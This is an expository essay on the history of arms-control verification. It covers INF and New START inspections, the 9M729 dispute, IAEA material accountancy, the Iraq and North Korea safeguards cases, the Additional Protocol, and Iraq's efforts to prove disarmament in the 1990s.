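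Like Khrushchev, Akhromeyev feared that inspectors would find weakness. Mikhail Gorbachev, the party's leader since March 1985, and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, came to think that inspections would embarrass the generals without helping the United States to win a war. Shevardnadze later described the opposition to inspection as "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Inspections could also help Gorbachev to supervise his own military industry, which had kept a good deal from the political leadership. He also had an economic motive. Making the History of 1989, an online archive of documents, links his arms cuts to an economy that could no longer support the armed forces.

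During the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the two sides almost exchanged positions. The United States had demanded inspections of any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union now proposed to let inspectors inside missile factories, while the latest American plan would have kept them outside the gates. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) found that the Soviet side made most of the 1987 proposals for more intrusive inspection. Some of these may have been bluffs, though internal Soviet papers suggest that officials seriously considered factory inspections. As agreement came closer, American officials began to worry about Soviet visitors at plants that made stealth aircraft and radar. They nicknamed the original American demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet officers inspect a breakfast-cereal factory, and the CIA recommended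 having no on-site inspections at all.

The negotiators also had to agree on how to inspect Votkinsk, a missile factory in the Urals. It had made the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile that the treaty would ban, and would go on making the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had the same first stage and looked alike from outside. Opening every missile container would have revealed far more about the SS-25 than Moscow wanted American inspectors to know. American engineers proposed an X-ray device at the factory gate to measure only the second stage, where the two missiles differed. It could identify an SS-20 without revealing the SS-25's design.

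The device made the trade-off less severe, as the theory requires, but it does not explain why Moscow was willing to discuss inspections. The Politburo had overruled Akhromeyev before American experts explained the technology to Soviet negotiators. The change of leaders probably mattered more. Vaynman's later book, described in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. In the theory, the severity of the trade-off depends on the weapon and the country. Neither changed much between 1983 and 1986, but different people were judging the risk.

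The type of government cannot explain the reversal either, because the Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union both when the country refused inspectors and when it accepted them. The party's institutions did, however, provide a way to overrule the army. The new openness also had limits. While Gorbachev negotiated over missiles, his government was running a large secret biological weapons programme and had not yet admitted that its radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the ABM Treaty.

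### How the INF Treaty worked

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988. The State Department's diplomatic history, *Milestones*, calls it the first treaty between the two countries that required them to destroy existing weapons rather than limit future ones. To begin verification, each government gave the other a list of its missiles and launchers and their locations, along with photographs and site diagrams. Each then updated its list every six months.

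In the summer of 1988, American and Soviet inspectors visited the sites the other side had listed and counted what they found. Without these baseline counts, nobody could have determined later whether all the missiles were gone. The inspections covered more than 100 Soviet sites and about 30 American ones, several of them in allied countries. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that the treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, so each needed its allies' permission to let the other's inspectors in.

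Inspectors then watched the destruction. Soviet crews blew up SS-20s at the Kapustin Yar test range, and American crews burned the rocket motors of their Pershing missiles and crushed the casings. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, an encyclopedia article, gives slightly different figures, 1,752 and 859, for the missiles the treaty required each country to remove, probably because it relies on earlier data. By either count, the Soviet Union gave up about twice as many. The treaty allowed both sides to remove the nuclear warheads first and keep them.

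When a base had got rid of its missiles, inspectors came back to confirm that it was empty. Each side could also return at short notice 20 times a year for three years, then 15 times a year for five years and 10 times a year for another five, or 185 times in all. A team gave 16 hours' notice before arriving in the country but named the site only after landing. The host then had nine hours to take the team there, which was not long enough to hide a missile regiment.

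Up to 30 American monitors lived at Votkinsk and checked what came out of the factory gate. Soviet monitors did the same outside a rocket plant in Magna, Utah. Soviet officials complained that the X-ray images covered a few centimetres more of the missile than the treaty allowed. The United States monitored the rest of the Soviet Union by satellite. The treaty let it ask for the roofs of SS-25 shelters to be opened at a base of its choice, so that it could check by satellite that no SS-20s were inside.

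The system checked little beyond the two parties' own declarations. Before the treaty, Moscow had supplied East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria with SS-23 missiles, a shorter-range type that the treaty banned. It did not mention this during the talks, and the missiles became public knowledge only in 1990. The treaty did not cover them because they belonged to other states, which later chose to destroy them. American officials accused Moscow of negotiating in bad faith.

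### What START and New START added

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union tried inspection on intermediate-range missiles, under the INF Treaty, before applying it to long-range missiles, where more was at stake. START I, the long-range treaty signed in 1991, was also harder to verify. A single banned missile anywhere proved a violation of the INF Treaty, but START I allowed thousands of weapons, so inspectors had to know whether each missile they saw was already on the list.

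The START I negotiators' answer was to require a unique serial number on each mobile long-range missile. New START, in force from 2011, extended the requirement to all long-range missiles and heavy bombers. When either side moved, converted or destroyed a missile or bomber, it had to notify the other side, usually within days. An inspector who found a missile at a base could compare its number with the latest notifications. A missile with no number, or with a number that belonged at another base, would have been evidence of cheating.

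START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, and inspectors checked that a missile did not carry more. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, so a missile built for ten counted as four if it carried four. This was fairer to a state that had removed warheads, but satellites cannot see how many warheads a missile carries.

An inspection under New START went roughly as follows. An American team of up to ten people gave at least 32 hours' notice and flew to Moscow or to Ulan-Ude in Siberia. After landing, it named the base it wanted to inspect, which then had to stop moving missiles. At the base, the team received a list of the missiles there and the number of warheads on each. It picked one missile, and the Russian crew exposed its front end, with each warhead covered to hide its shape. The inspectors counted the covered objects. If the list gave four warheads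 but they counted five objects, and the crew said that one was a decoy, the inspectors could use a radiation detector to check that it was not nuclear.

The team chose one missile out of 50, and staff at the base could not know in advance which one it would be. If a fifth of all Russian missiles had carried an extra warhead, one random choice would have had a 20% chance of finding one, and ten choices in a year would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). A few overloaded missiles would probably have escaped notice, but they would have changed the nuclear balance very little.

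New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed missiles or bombers. The two countries carried out 328 inspections under the treaty and had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023. They had carried out more than 1,000 inspections under START I, which allowed more types of inspection. New START also did not provide for permanent monitors at Votkinsk, who had left when START I expired in December 2009. Russia instead had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the factory, so that American satellites could look for it.

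### The 9M729

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended on 31 May 2001, ten years after the deadline for destroying the missiles. The ban had no end date, but from then on each side relied on satellites and other intelligence to check compliance. Later that decade, according to American intelligence, Russia began testing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, whose range exceeded the treaty's lower limit of 500 kilometres.

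Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had first tested the 9M729 missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to shorter distances. The treaty allowed tests beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, so each test looked legal on its own. Together, the tests allowed Russia to develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range. The United States had raised the matter privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in 2014, but it did not reveal the missile's name until late 2017 and never published the flight data.

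Governments have a reason to hold back such evidence, because showing how they caught a violation may help the violator hide the next one. Coe and Vaynman compare this problem to the trade-off in inspections. The secrecy also made it easier for Russia to deny the charge. In January 2019 the Russian defence ministry displayed what it said were the missile's container and launcher, and said the missile had a maximum range of 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away, arguing that nobody can judge a missile's range from a parked launcher. Russia also accused the United States of violations, mainly of having missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles.

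The American case was probably right. The NATO allies, some of them doubtful at first, endorsed it in December 2018. The war in Ukraine later provided more direct evidence. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister told Reuters that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukrainian targets since August, and a Ukrainian official said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine has an interest in making such a claim, but if the distance is even roughly correct, the range Russia had given for the missile was false.

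Inspectors would probably not have found the 9M729 missile even if inspections had continued until the violation. The monitors at Votkinsk had watched a ballistic-missile factory, while a different company, Novator in Yekaterinburg, developed the missile. Short-notice teams could visit only places that the treaty listed. Continuing the inspections might have made cheating look riskier, but inspectors would have needed access to undeclared sites to catch this missile, and both governments had rejected such access in 1987.

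Baker finds no known major failure by the strongest verification systems, among which he includes the INF Treaty's, and says that system detected the attempt to build a banned missile, the 9M729. That is true, but years passed between the first tests and an accusation, and Russia had deployed the missile by 2018. The United States suspended its participation in February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August. American officials objected to the 9M729 and also complained that the treaty did not bind China, which refused limits and had built many missiles with the banned ranges. The United States tested its own ground-launched cruise missile sixteen days after leaving.

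### New START without inspectors

The United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and never resumed them. In August 2022, six months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia formally closed its sites to inspectors, saying Western sanctions and flight bans kept Russian teams from travelling to the United States. In January 2023 the US State Department told Congress it could not certify Russia's compliance, and in February Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty.

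Putin's explanation sounded much like Khrushchev's. He said that the West had helped Ukraine attack bases used by Russian long-range bombers, and that it was absurd to let NATO countries inspect such bases now. The worry had some basis, because Ukrainian drones had struck one of the bases, at Engels, in December 2022. It was also convenient, since Russia could use the treaty as leverage over American support for Ukraine. Inspections that were safe enough in 2011 may have become too revealing once the two countries were on opposite sides of a war. If so, the trade-off between transparency and security can ruin an agreement years after it takes effect.

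In the last full exchange of data, which covered September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and the United States declared 1,420. The United States stopped sending most of its own data during 2023 in response to the suspension. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia had probably stayed close to the limit in 2024 and may have exceeded it slightly at times, but it could not be more exact without inspections.

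In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired in February 2026 if the United States did the same, but the two governments never made a formal agreement. What is known about the two arsenals now comes from intelligence and outside estimates. In early 2025 the Federation of American Scientists put Russia's military stockpile at about 4,300 warheads and America's at about 3,700, with about 1,700 on each side deployed on long-range missiles or at bomber bases. It had earlier estimated that both countries could roughly double the number deployed by fully loading their existing missiles and bombers. Satellites would not detect most of that increase, because the extra warheads would be inside missiles already in silos and submarines.

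## How nuclear safeguards missed Iraq and caught North Korea

Missile inspectors count large objects, many of which carried serial numbers under START I and New START. IAEA inspectors cannot count much of what they check, because uranium and plutonium pass through factories as powder, liquid or gas. Instead, they compare the amount of material in a factory's records with the amount present, much as auditors would check the grain in a warehouse.

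This method is material accountancy, and the IAEA's 2022 glossary of safeguards terms gives its formula:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between the stock a plant should hold at the end of a period and the stock it is found to hold. The expected stock is the stock at the beginning of the period, plus everything added, minus everything removed. If a plant starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, it should hold 40 kg at the end. If inspectors find 38 kg, the MUF is 2 kg.

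At a power reactor, the uranium sits inside fuel assemblies that inspectors can count, so the amount missing should be zero. At a plant that dissolves or grinds nuclear material, the amount is seldom zero even if the managers are honest, because no measurement is exact and some material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors there have to judge whether the missing amount is larger than measurement error can explain.

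They also need to know how much would matter. The IAEA's unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. (Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and at least 20% of highly enriched uranium.)

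Inspectors must also detect missing material before a state can make it into a bomb. The IAEA estimates that a well-prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, plutonium in spent reactor fuel in one to three months, and low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment, in three to twelve months. The IAEA's 2001 glossary sets goals for detecting a sudden removal: one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that is not in spent fuel, three months if it is, and one year for less enriched material. Inspectors could therefore meet the one-month goal and still detect a removal of plutonium metal only after the state had turned it into bomb parts.

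### Why measuring is not enough

If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1%, its yearly balance is uncertain by about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The IAEA usually designs its statistical tests so that a plant from which nothing has been taken has at most a 5% chance of setting off an alarm. If the standard deviation of the error is 80 kg, the alarm should sound only when more than about 130 kg seems to be missing. A state that took 8 kg, enough for a bomb, would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. The chance would reach 90%, the level the 2001 glossary calls high, only if the state took about 235 kg. Inspectors call hiding a theft within measurement error "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for).

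More frequent balances help. In one month the same plant handles about 670 kg, so the error falls to less than 7 kg (ignoring errors in measuring the stock inside the plant). A sudden removal of 20 kg would then set off the alarm about nine times in ten. But a thief could take less than a kilogram every month. Adding up the monthly results would reveal the theft only if the errors were random and partly cancelled out. If a scale always reads 1% too high, the errors again add up to 80 kg over a year.

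The IAEA therefore also uses seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has moved the material. Inspectors need not remeasure the contents of a container if its seal is intact, and a broken seal gives them reason to investigate even if the records show no material missing. But seals and cameras need regular visits. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994), North Korea restricted inspections in 1993, and the cameras at its plutonium plant stopped working at times. When inspectors returned in March 1994, they found broken seals and had to take new samples and radiation readings to check whether the plant had been running.

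All these tools check material that a state has declared. They cannot find material that it never reported.

### Iraq's parallel programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. IAEA inspectors came twice a year to Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad, and checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, estimates that these facilities took up not much more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about secret work in Iraq, but the agency had no firm information. Its agreements allowed it to request special inspections at other locations, but it had never requested one at an undeclared site.

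In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its nuclear work and admit inspectors. Iraq first denied having any material usable in weapons, then admitted to some. The first team arrived in May and soon located most of the material that had been under safeguards. Iraqi staff had moved some of the highly enriched uranium during the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland. They helped the inspectors check it. The declared stock was largely intact, as the agency's earlier inspections had indicated.

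The rest of the programme was elsewhere. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, inspectors noticed an enormous electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme of the Second World War, studied the photographs. Tarmiya turned out to be a plant for calutrons, machines that use giant magnets to separate uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium. The United States abandoned this method once it had a better one. Thorne disagrees with commentators who called Iraq's version obsolete, arguing that it was practical for a government that did not care about cost.

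The magnets were harder to find. Just after the first team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. The second team traced the discs to a military camp, where guards kept the inspectors out for three days while the discs disappeared. Inspectors arrived unannounced at another camp, where two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment.

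On 7 July 1991, facing a deadline from the Security Council, Iraq declared three methods of enriching uranium. It also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Some came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some was a by-product of Iraq's fertiliser industry. By the IAEA's measure for natural uranium, the total was about 40 significant quantities, although enriching it would have taken years. In September inspectors seized documents in Baghdad that described work on bomb design.

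Iraq aimed to build its first weapon in 1991. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) thinks that a bomb made with Iraq's own enriched uranium would not have been ready before late 1992. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* mentions a programme that was expected to produce large amounts of enriched uranium by the mid-1990s. The Gulf War therefore probably stopped Iraq a few years before it would have had a steady supply of bombs.

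Iraq's declared uranium was dangerous too. In 1995 the IAEA learned that Iraq, shortly after invading Kuwait in August 1990, had begun a crash programme to build one bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its safeguarded reactor fuel. Experts cited by FAS thought Iraq could have made a workable device this way in six to 24 months. Inspectors visited only twice a year, so Iraq could have taken the fuel just after one visit and had almost six months before the next. The agency would probably have learned that the fuel was missing before Iraq had a weapon, but perhaps not long before.

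The programme also shows how well a dictatorship can keep a secret. David Kay, one of the chief inspectors, estimated that the programme employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. It still stayed secret until a war gave inspectors access.

### North Korea's mismatched samples

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union would not otherwise supply it with power reactors. The treaty gave it 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force. The agreement took effect in April 1992, nearly five years late (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*).

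North Korea's first declaration, in May, listed a small reactor at Yongbyon and a "radiochemical laboratory", which was really a reprocessing plant, where plutonium is separated from spent fuel. American intelligence had spotted the reactor in the 1980s and the press had reported the plant in 1989, so North Korea could hardly have left them out. It said it had reprocessed fuel at the plant only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 100 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods.

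Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle plutonium. The North Koreans were willing to provide highly radioactive waste but had to improvise a way to reach it. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994) describes three ways in which the laboratory results contradicted the declaration.

Inspectors could date the residue in the glove boxes by how much of its plutonium had decayed. Plutonium comes in several isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. One of them, plutonium-241, decays into another element, americium-241, with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so any that inspectors find later has built up since. About 5% of the plutonium-241 has decayed after one year, 9% after two and 13% after three. If North Korea had reprocessed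 fuel only once, in 1990, as it claimed, all the residue would have been the same age. Instead, the samples pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The plutonium also did not match the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the higher the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium. Some plutonium always remains in the waste, and it should have the same share of plutonium-240 as the plutonium separated from the same fuel. In North Korea's samples the shares differed, so the separated plutonium and the waste came at least partly from different fuel. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, compared them to two gloves that did not match in a briefing to the Security Council (IAEA 1993). The matching plutonium and waste should therefore have been somewhere else.

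Finally, the inspectors calculated that the fuel had been in the reactor longer, or at higher power, than North Korea had declared, so it would have contained more plutonium.

Inspectors could not tell from the isotopes how much plutonium was missing, since a drop of waste has the same proportions whether it comes from ten grams or ten kilograms. They considered two explanations. North Korea might have reprocessed extra fuel from an older research reactor, which would have yielded a few tens of grams at most. Or it might have secretly removed fuel from the Yongbyon reactor and obtained several kilograms. Albright put the possible total at 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two bombs, but warned that such estimates might be high because nobody wanted to guess too low.

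Reprocessing waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had separated. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix told the Council that separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. The United States gave the IAEA satellite photographs of two sites at Yongbyon where North Korea might be hiding waste. One was a building near the reprocessing plant. Early photographs showed two storeys and two trenches, apparently for pipes, leading to the plant. Later photographs showed the lower storey covered with earth. IAEA officials who visited the building in September 1992, before seeing the photographs, noticed only a one-storey military store. The other site had the layout of a nuclear waste store, much like one at Tuwaitha in Iraq, until North Korea covered it with soil and planted trees.

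North Korea said both places were military sites and refused to let inspectors sample them. In February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, and the Board of Governors supported him. The following month North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance (*Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1993).

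Pak (1995) gave the North Korean government's answer in *Letter dated 21 March 1995 from the Permanent Representative*. The government said that its scientists had changed the proportions in the waste tank by pouring in liquid from a 1975 experiment, that the IAEA had wrongly used average figures for the whole reactor instead of those for the damaged rods, and that the satellite photographs were forged. The first two claims could explain part of the evidence, and Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials accepted this. But neither explains the three ages of plutonium in the glove boxes. North Korea's refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence on its own, but Blix had offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, and North Korea would not discuss a special inspection at all.

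The agency had improved its methods since Iraq, but North Korea was also an easier case. North Korea had declared the reprocessing plant and let inspectors take samples there, whereas Iraq had hidden its enrichment plants. Outside intelligence was important in both countries. Without the American photographs, the inspectors in North Korea would have known that waste was missing but not where to look.

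In 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct its history from the fuel rods. It is still uncertain whether North Korea had already replaced the fuel during a shutdown in 1989. Jung, Bosse and Göttsche (2025), in *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis*, tested whether inspectors could find out from the reprocessing waste. They simulated the isotopes in a waste tank with and without a change of fuel in 1989, and their statistical method identified the right history in both cases. It could also detect a false declaration about how heavily the reactor had used its fuel. But the samples were simulated, and taking real ones would again require North Korea's permission. The question also matters less than it did in 1993, because the simulations put total plutonium production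 up to 2018 at about 79 kg without the early change of fuel and 83 kg with it.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

Before Iraq, the IAEA had mostly checked whether states' declarations were correct. Afterwards it also tried to check whether they were complete. In 1993 it began a programme to strengthen safeguards. Some measures, such as taking swipe samples during ordinary inspections, needed no new legal powers. For those that did, the Board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997, which each state must accept separately. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) says the protocol is meant to help the agency give assurance about undeclared activities as well as declared ones.

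A state with a protocol must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, including research that uses no nuclear material. It must describe every building on its nuclear sites and report its exports of specialised nuclear equipment. Inspectors can go anywhere on a declared nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also ask to take samples elsewhere. If the state cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them another way, such as letting them take samples nearby.

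In Iraq, these rules would have given inspectors access to the three-quarters of Tuwaitha they had not visited. They would have been less useful at Tarmiya, because the agency would first have needed a reason to go there. At Yongbyon, inspectors would have had a much stronger claim to enter the half-buried building, and North Korea could have kept them out only by breaking a more specific promise.

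The protocol doesn't allow inspectors to search a country at will. Calutrons use so much electricity that Tarmiya looked suspicious, but a modern centrifuge plant needs far less power and can fit inside an ordinary industrial building. If a state built one with domestically made parts, supplied it with unreported uranium and prevented leaks, inspectors might never learn where to look. Inspectors would also struggle to find work on the bomb itself, since computer calculations and tests of conventional explosives need no nuclear material. And a state can stop applying the protocol, as Iran did in February 2021, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

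The IAEA does not conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use unless the state has an additional protocol in force and a long evaluation has found no sign of secret nuclear work. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* reports that by the end of 2020 the agency had reached this conclusion for 72 of the 131 states applying a protocol. For the other 59, and for 44 states with safeguards but no protocol, it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful use.

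By the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a full safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Many were autocracies. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) lists protocols in force in Azerbaijan, Angola and Afghanistan, although Afghanistan accepted its protocol before the Taliban returned to power. Cuba, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates also had one. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela did not, while Algeria, Belarus and Myanmar had signed protocols that were not yet in force. Argentina and Brazil, both democracies, had no protocol either. Many of the states that accepted one had no nuclear industry to inspect, so the list is weak evidence of how willing autocracies are to open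 sensitive sites.

China and Russia both have protocols, but as nuclear-armed parties to the NPT they accepted much narrower duties. China's protocol mainly requires it to report on its nuclear dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons. The IAEA inspects only selected facilities in the two countries, under agreements they offered voluntarily. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA reached the same conclusion for both countries in 2024: the material at those facilities was still in peaceful use, or the governments had withdrawn it from safeguards as their agreements allow.

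## How a state proves that its weapons programme has ended

A state that says it has destroyed its weapons is asking inspectors to confirm that those weapons no longer exist. Inspectors can count the weapons if they watch the destruction. If nobody watched or kept records, they have to start with what the state once had and subtract what it used and what it can prove it destroyed, and an error in any of these figures can look like a hidden stock.

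Iraq's chemical bombs show how large such a gap can be. Iraq told UN inspectors that it had used up 19,500 of them in its war with Iran in the 1980s. An air force document that inspectors saw in 1998, but received only in late 2002, put the number at 13,000. That left 6,500 bombs unaccounted for, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Hans Blix, by then the chief UN inspector, told the Security Council in February 2003 that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", though he could not rule out that they did. The United States invaded the next month, and its search teams found no such stock.

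### What Iraq destroyed in 1991

After the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to destroy its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. Trade sanctions were to stay in place until Iraq complied. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to supervise this work and left the nuclear programme to the IAEA. UNSCOM's inspectors had wider powers than most treaties give. They could enter any site without notice, copy documents, question officials and fly over the country. They supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent.

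Iraq destroyed much of the rest in secret, mostly in the summer of 1991. Pauly (2025), in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, draws on Iraqi records that American forces captured in 2003, including recordings of Saddam's meetings. He finds that Saddam expected the inspections to be short. His son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons programmes, persuaded him to declare only what the UN already knew about. Iraqi officials destroyed most of the undeclared weapons without the supervision that the Council had ordered, and they also destroyed the records that could have proved the destruction.

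Inspectors could later confirm some of the secret destruction, especially of large objects that someone else had counted. The Soviet Union had sold Iraq 819 Scud missiles. UNSCOM compared that number with Iraqi firing records and wreckage it dug up, and eventually accounted for all but two. The destruction of anthrax was much harder to confirm. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres and poured what remained into the ground. Soil samples could show that Iraq had dumped anthrax, but not how much, and UNSCOM thought Iraq could have made about three times the declared amount.

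### The missing growth medium

At first Iraq denied ever having had a biological weapons programme. Charles Duelfer, who led the CIA's post-war inquiry, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Iraq had kept its main production plant by claiming to make animal feed there (*The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence*, 2005).

UNSCOM uncovered Iraq's biological weapons programme largely through trade records. Suppliers' invoices showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient on which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraqi hospitals, which used it to test patients for infections, needed less than 200 kg a year. Iraq had also bought it in large drums, although hospitals normally buy small packs because the medium spoils once opened. Inspectors could find only about 22 tonnes. Iraq said it had sent the rest to provincial hospitals, where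 rioters had destroyed it in 1991.

In May 1995 Saddam's advisers discussed what to admit. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to acknowledge a past programme, because France and Russia could not defend Iraq in the Security Council while the gap was so large. Kamel wanted to explain the missing 17 tonnes without revealing that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons. In July Iraq admitted making the agents but denied filling any weapons with them.

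Kamel fled to Jordan on 7 August. Within a week, Iraqi officials had drawn up a list of what he knew, and Iraq then admitted to the biological bombs and missile warheads. Officials also packed documents and equipment into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamel's chicken farm and tipped off the inspectors, to put the blame on him. Kamel told UN interviewers that Iraq had destroyed all its weapons, but this statement received far less attention than his account of what Iraq had hidden.

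In November Aziz told Saddam that the UN had proof of 200 biological bombs and "we must prove that they have been destroyed". By then Iraq had destroyed many of the records it needed.

### Why admissions made Iraq less credible

According to the CIA's later reviews, which Pauly quotes, Iraq was trying to be honest about its weapons programmes in 1995, but its admissions convinced foreign analysts that it was good at hiding things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst is 90% sure that Iraq has hidden weapons and thinks a search has a 50% chance of missing them. If the search finds nothing, the analyst should still be about 82% sure (0.45 ÷ 0.55). If the analyst then learns that Iraq hid a whole biological programme for four years, and raises the chance of missing weapons to 90%, the analyst should be about 89% sure after the same search. Analysts therefore learn very little from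 a search that finds nothing when the government has a reputation for concealment.

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, similarly argues that both further admissions and further denials by Iraq made the UN less likely to lift sanctions. *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020) gives the example of a filament-winding machine, which can be used to make centrifuge parts. Once inspectors seemed to have forgotten about it, admitting to it would only have led them to ask what else was missing.

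Saddam's officials made the problem worse by continuing to act as if they had something to hide, even after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*. They had reason to be cautious, because disclosure had been dangerous for years and Saddam could change his mind. Mahdi Obeidi, who had led the centrifuge programme, buried designs and parts in his garden in 1992 on his superiors' orders and left them there until after the invasion.

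Duelfer testified that ministers avoided giving Saddam bad news and often had to guess what he wanted, so sensitive decisions left few written orders. Some of Saddam's closest advisers did not know whether Iraq still had banned weapons. In 1998, just before he stopped the inspections, Saddam assured his colleagues, "We have nothing; not even one screw." A personalist ruler may struggle to prove that he has disarmed even when he wants to, because his subordinates doubt his orders and fear what will happen if they obey them.

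Pauly accepts much of this but thinks it puts too much blame on Iraq. In March 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq gave up its weapons. In October 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official American policy. By then Saddam was telling advisers that he could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

Both explanations are probably right, but for different periods. Before August 1995, officials mostly hid things because Saddam had told them to. Afterwards, their fear of him and the lack of any credible reward for compliance mattered more.

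A third explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. He told an FBI interviewer in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react to his refusal to admit inspectors. Pauly finds no new support for this explanation in the captured records, and Iraq had always denied having the weapons. Saddam may have welcomed Iran's uncertainty without having planned it.

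### Inspectors and spies

Iraq complained that the inspectors were spies, and some evidence supports the complaint. UNSCOM relied on governments for experts, aerial photographs and equipment. In the later 1990s it also listened to the radio traffic of Iraqi security units to learn how they moved banned items. Many of these units also protected Saddam. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's operations to gather intelligence for its own purposes, and that American technicians had hidden listening equipment in the UN's monitoring system without UNSCOM's knowledge. American officials confirmed part of this.

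Iraq had stopped cooperating with inspectors in August 1998. In December, after the inspectors left, the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. William Arkin, a military analyst who examined the target list for the Washington Post, found that 49 of 100 targets belonged to Saddam's leadership and security apparatus and 13 were linked to banned weapons or missiles. Iraq was an extreme case of the transparency-security trade-off, because what inspectors learned about Saddam's security system could also help someone kill him.

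The spying gave Saddam a good reason to keep inspectors out, and he did so for almost four years after the bombing. It does not explain the original deception, which began in 1991. Koch and colleagues, who often favour military threats against violators, judge the bombing counterproductive.

### The mistaken judgement of 2003

Saddam readmitted inspectors in November 2002, as the United States prepared to invade. Pauly concedes that his theory cannot explain this, because Saddam had no credible promise of relief. The threat of invasion probably explains it better.

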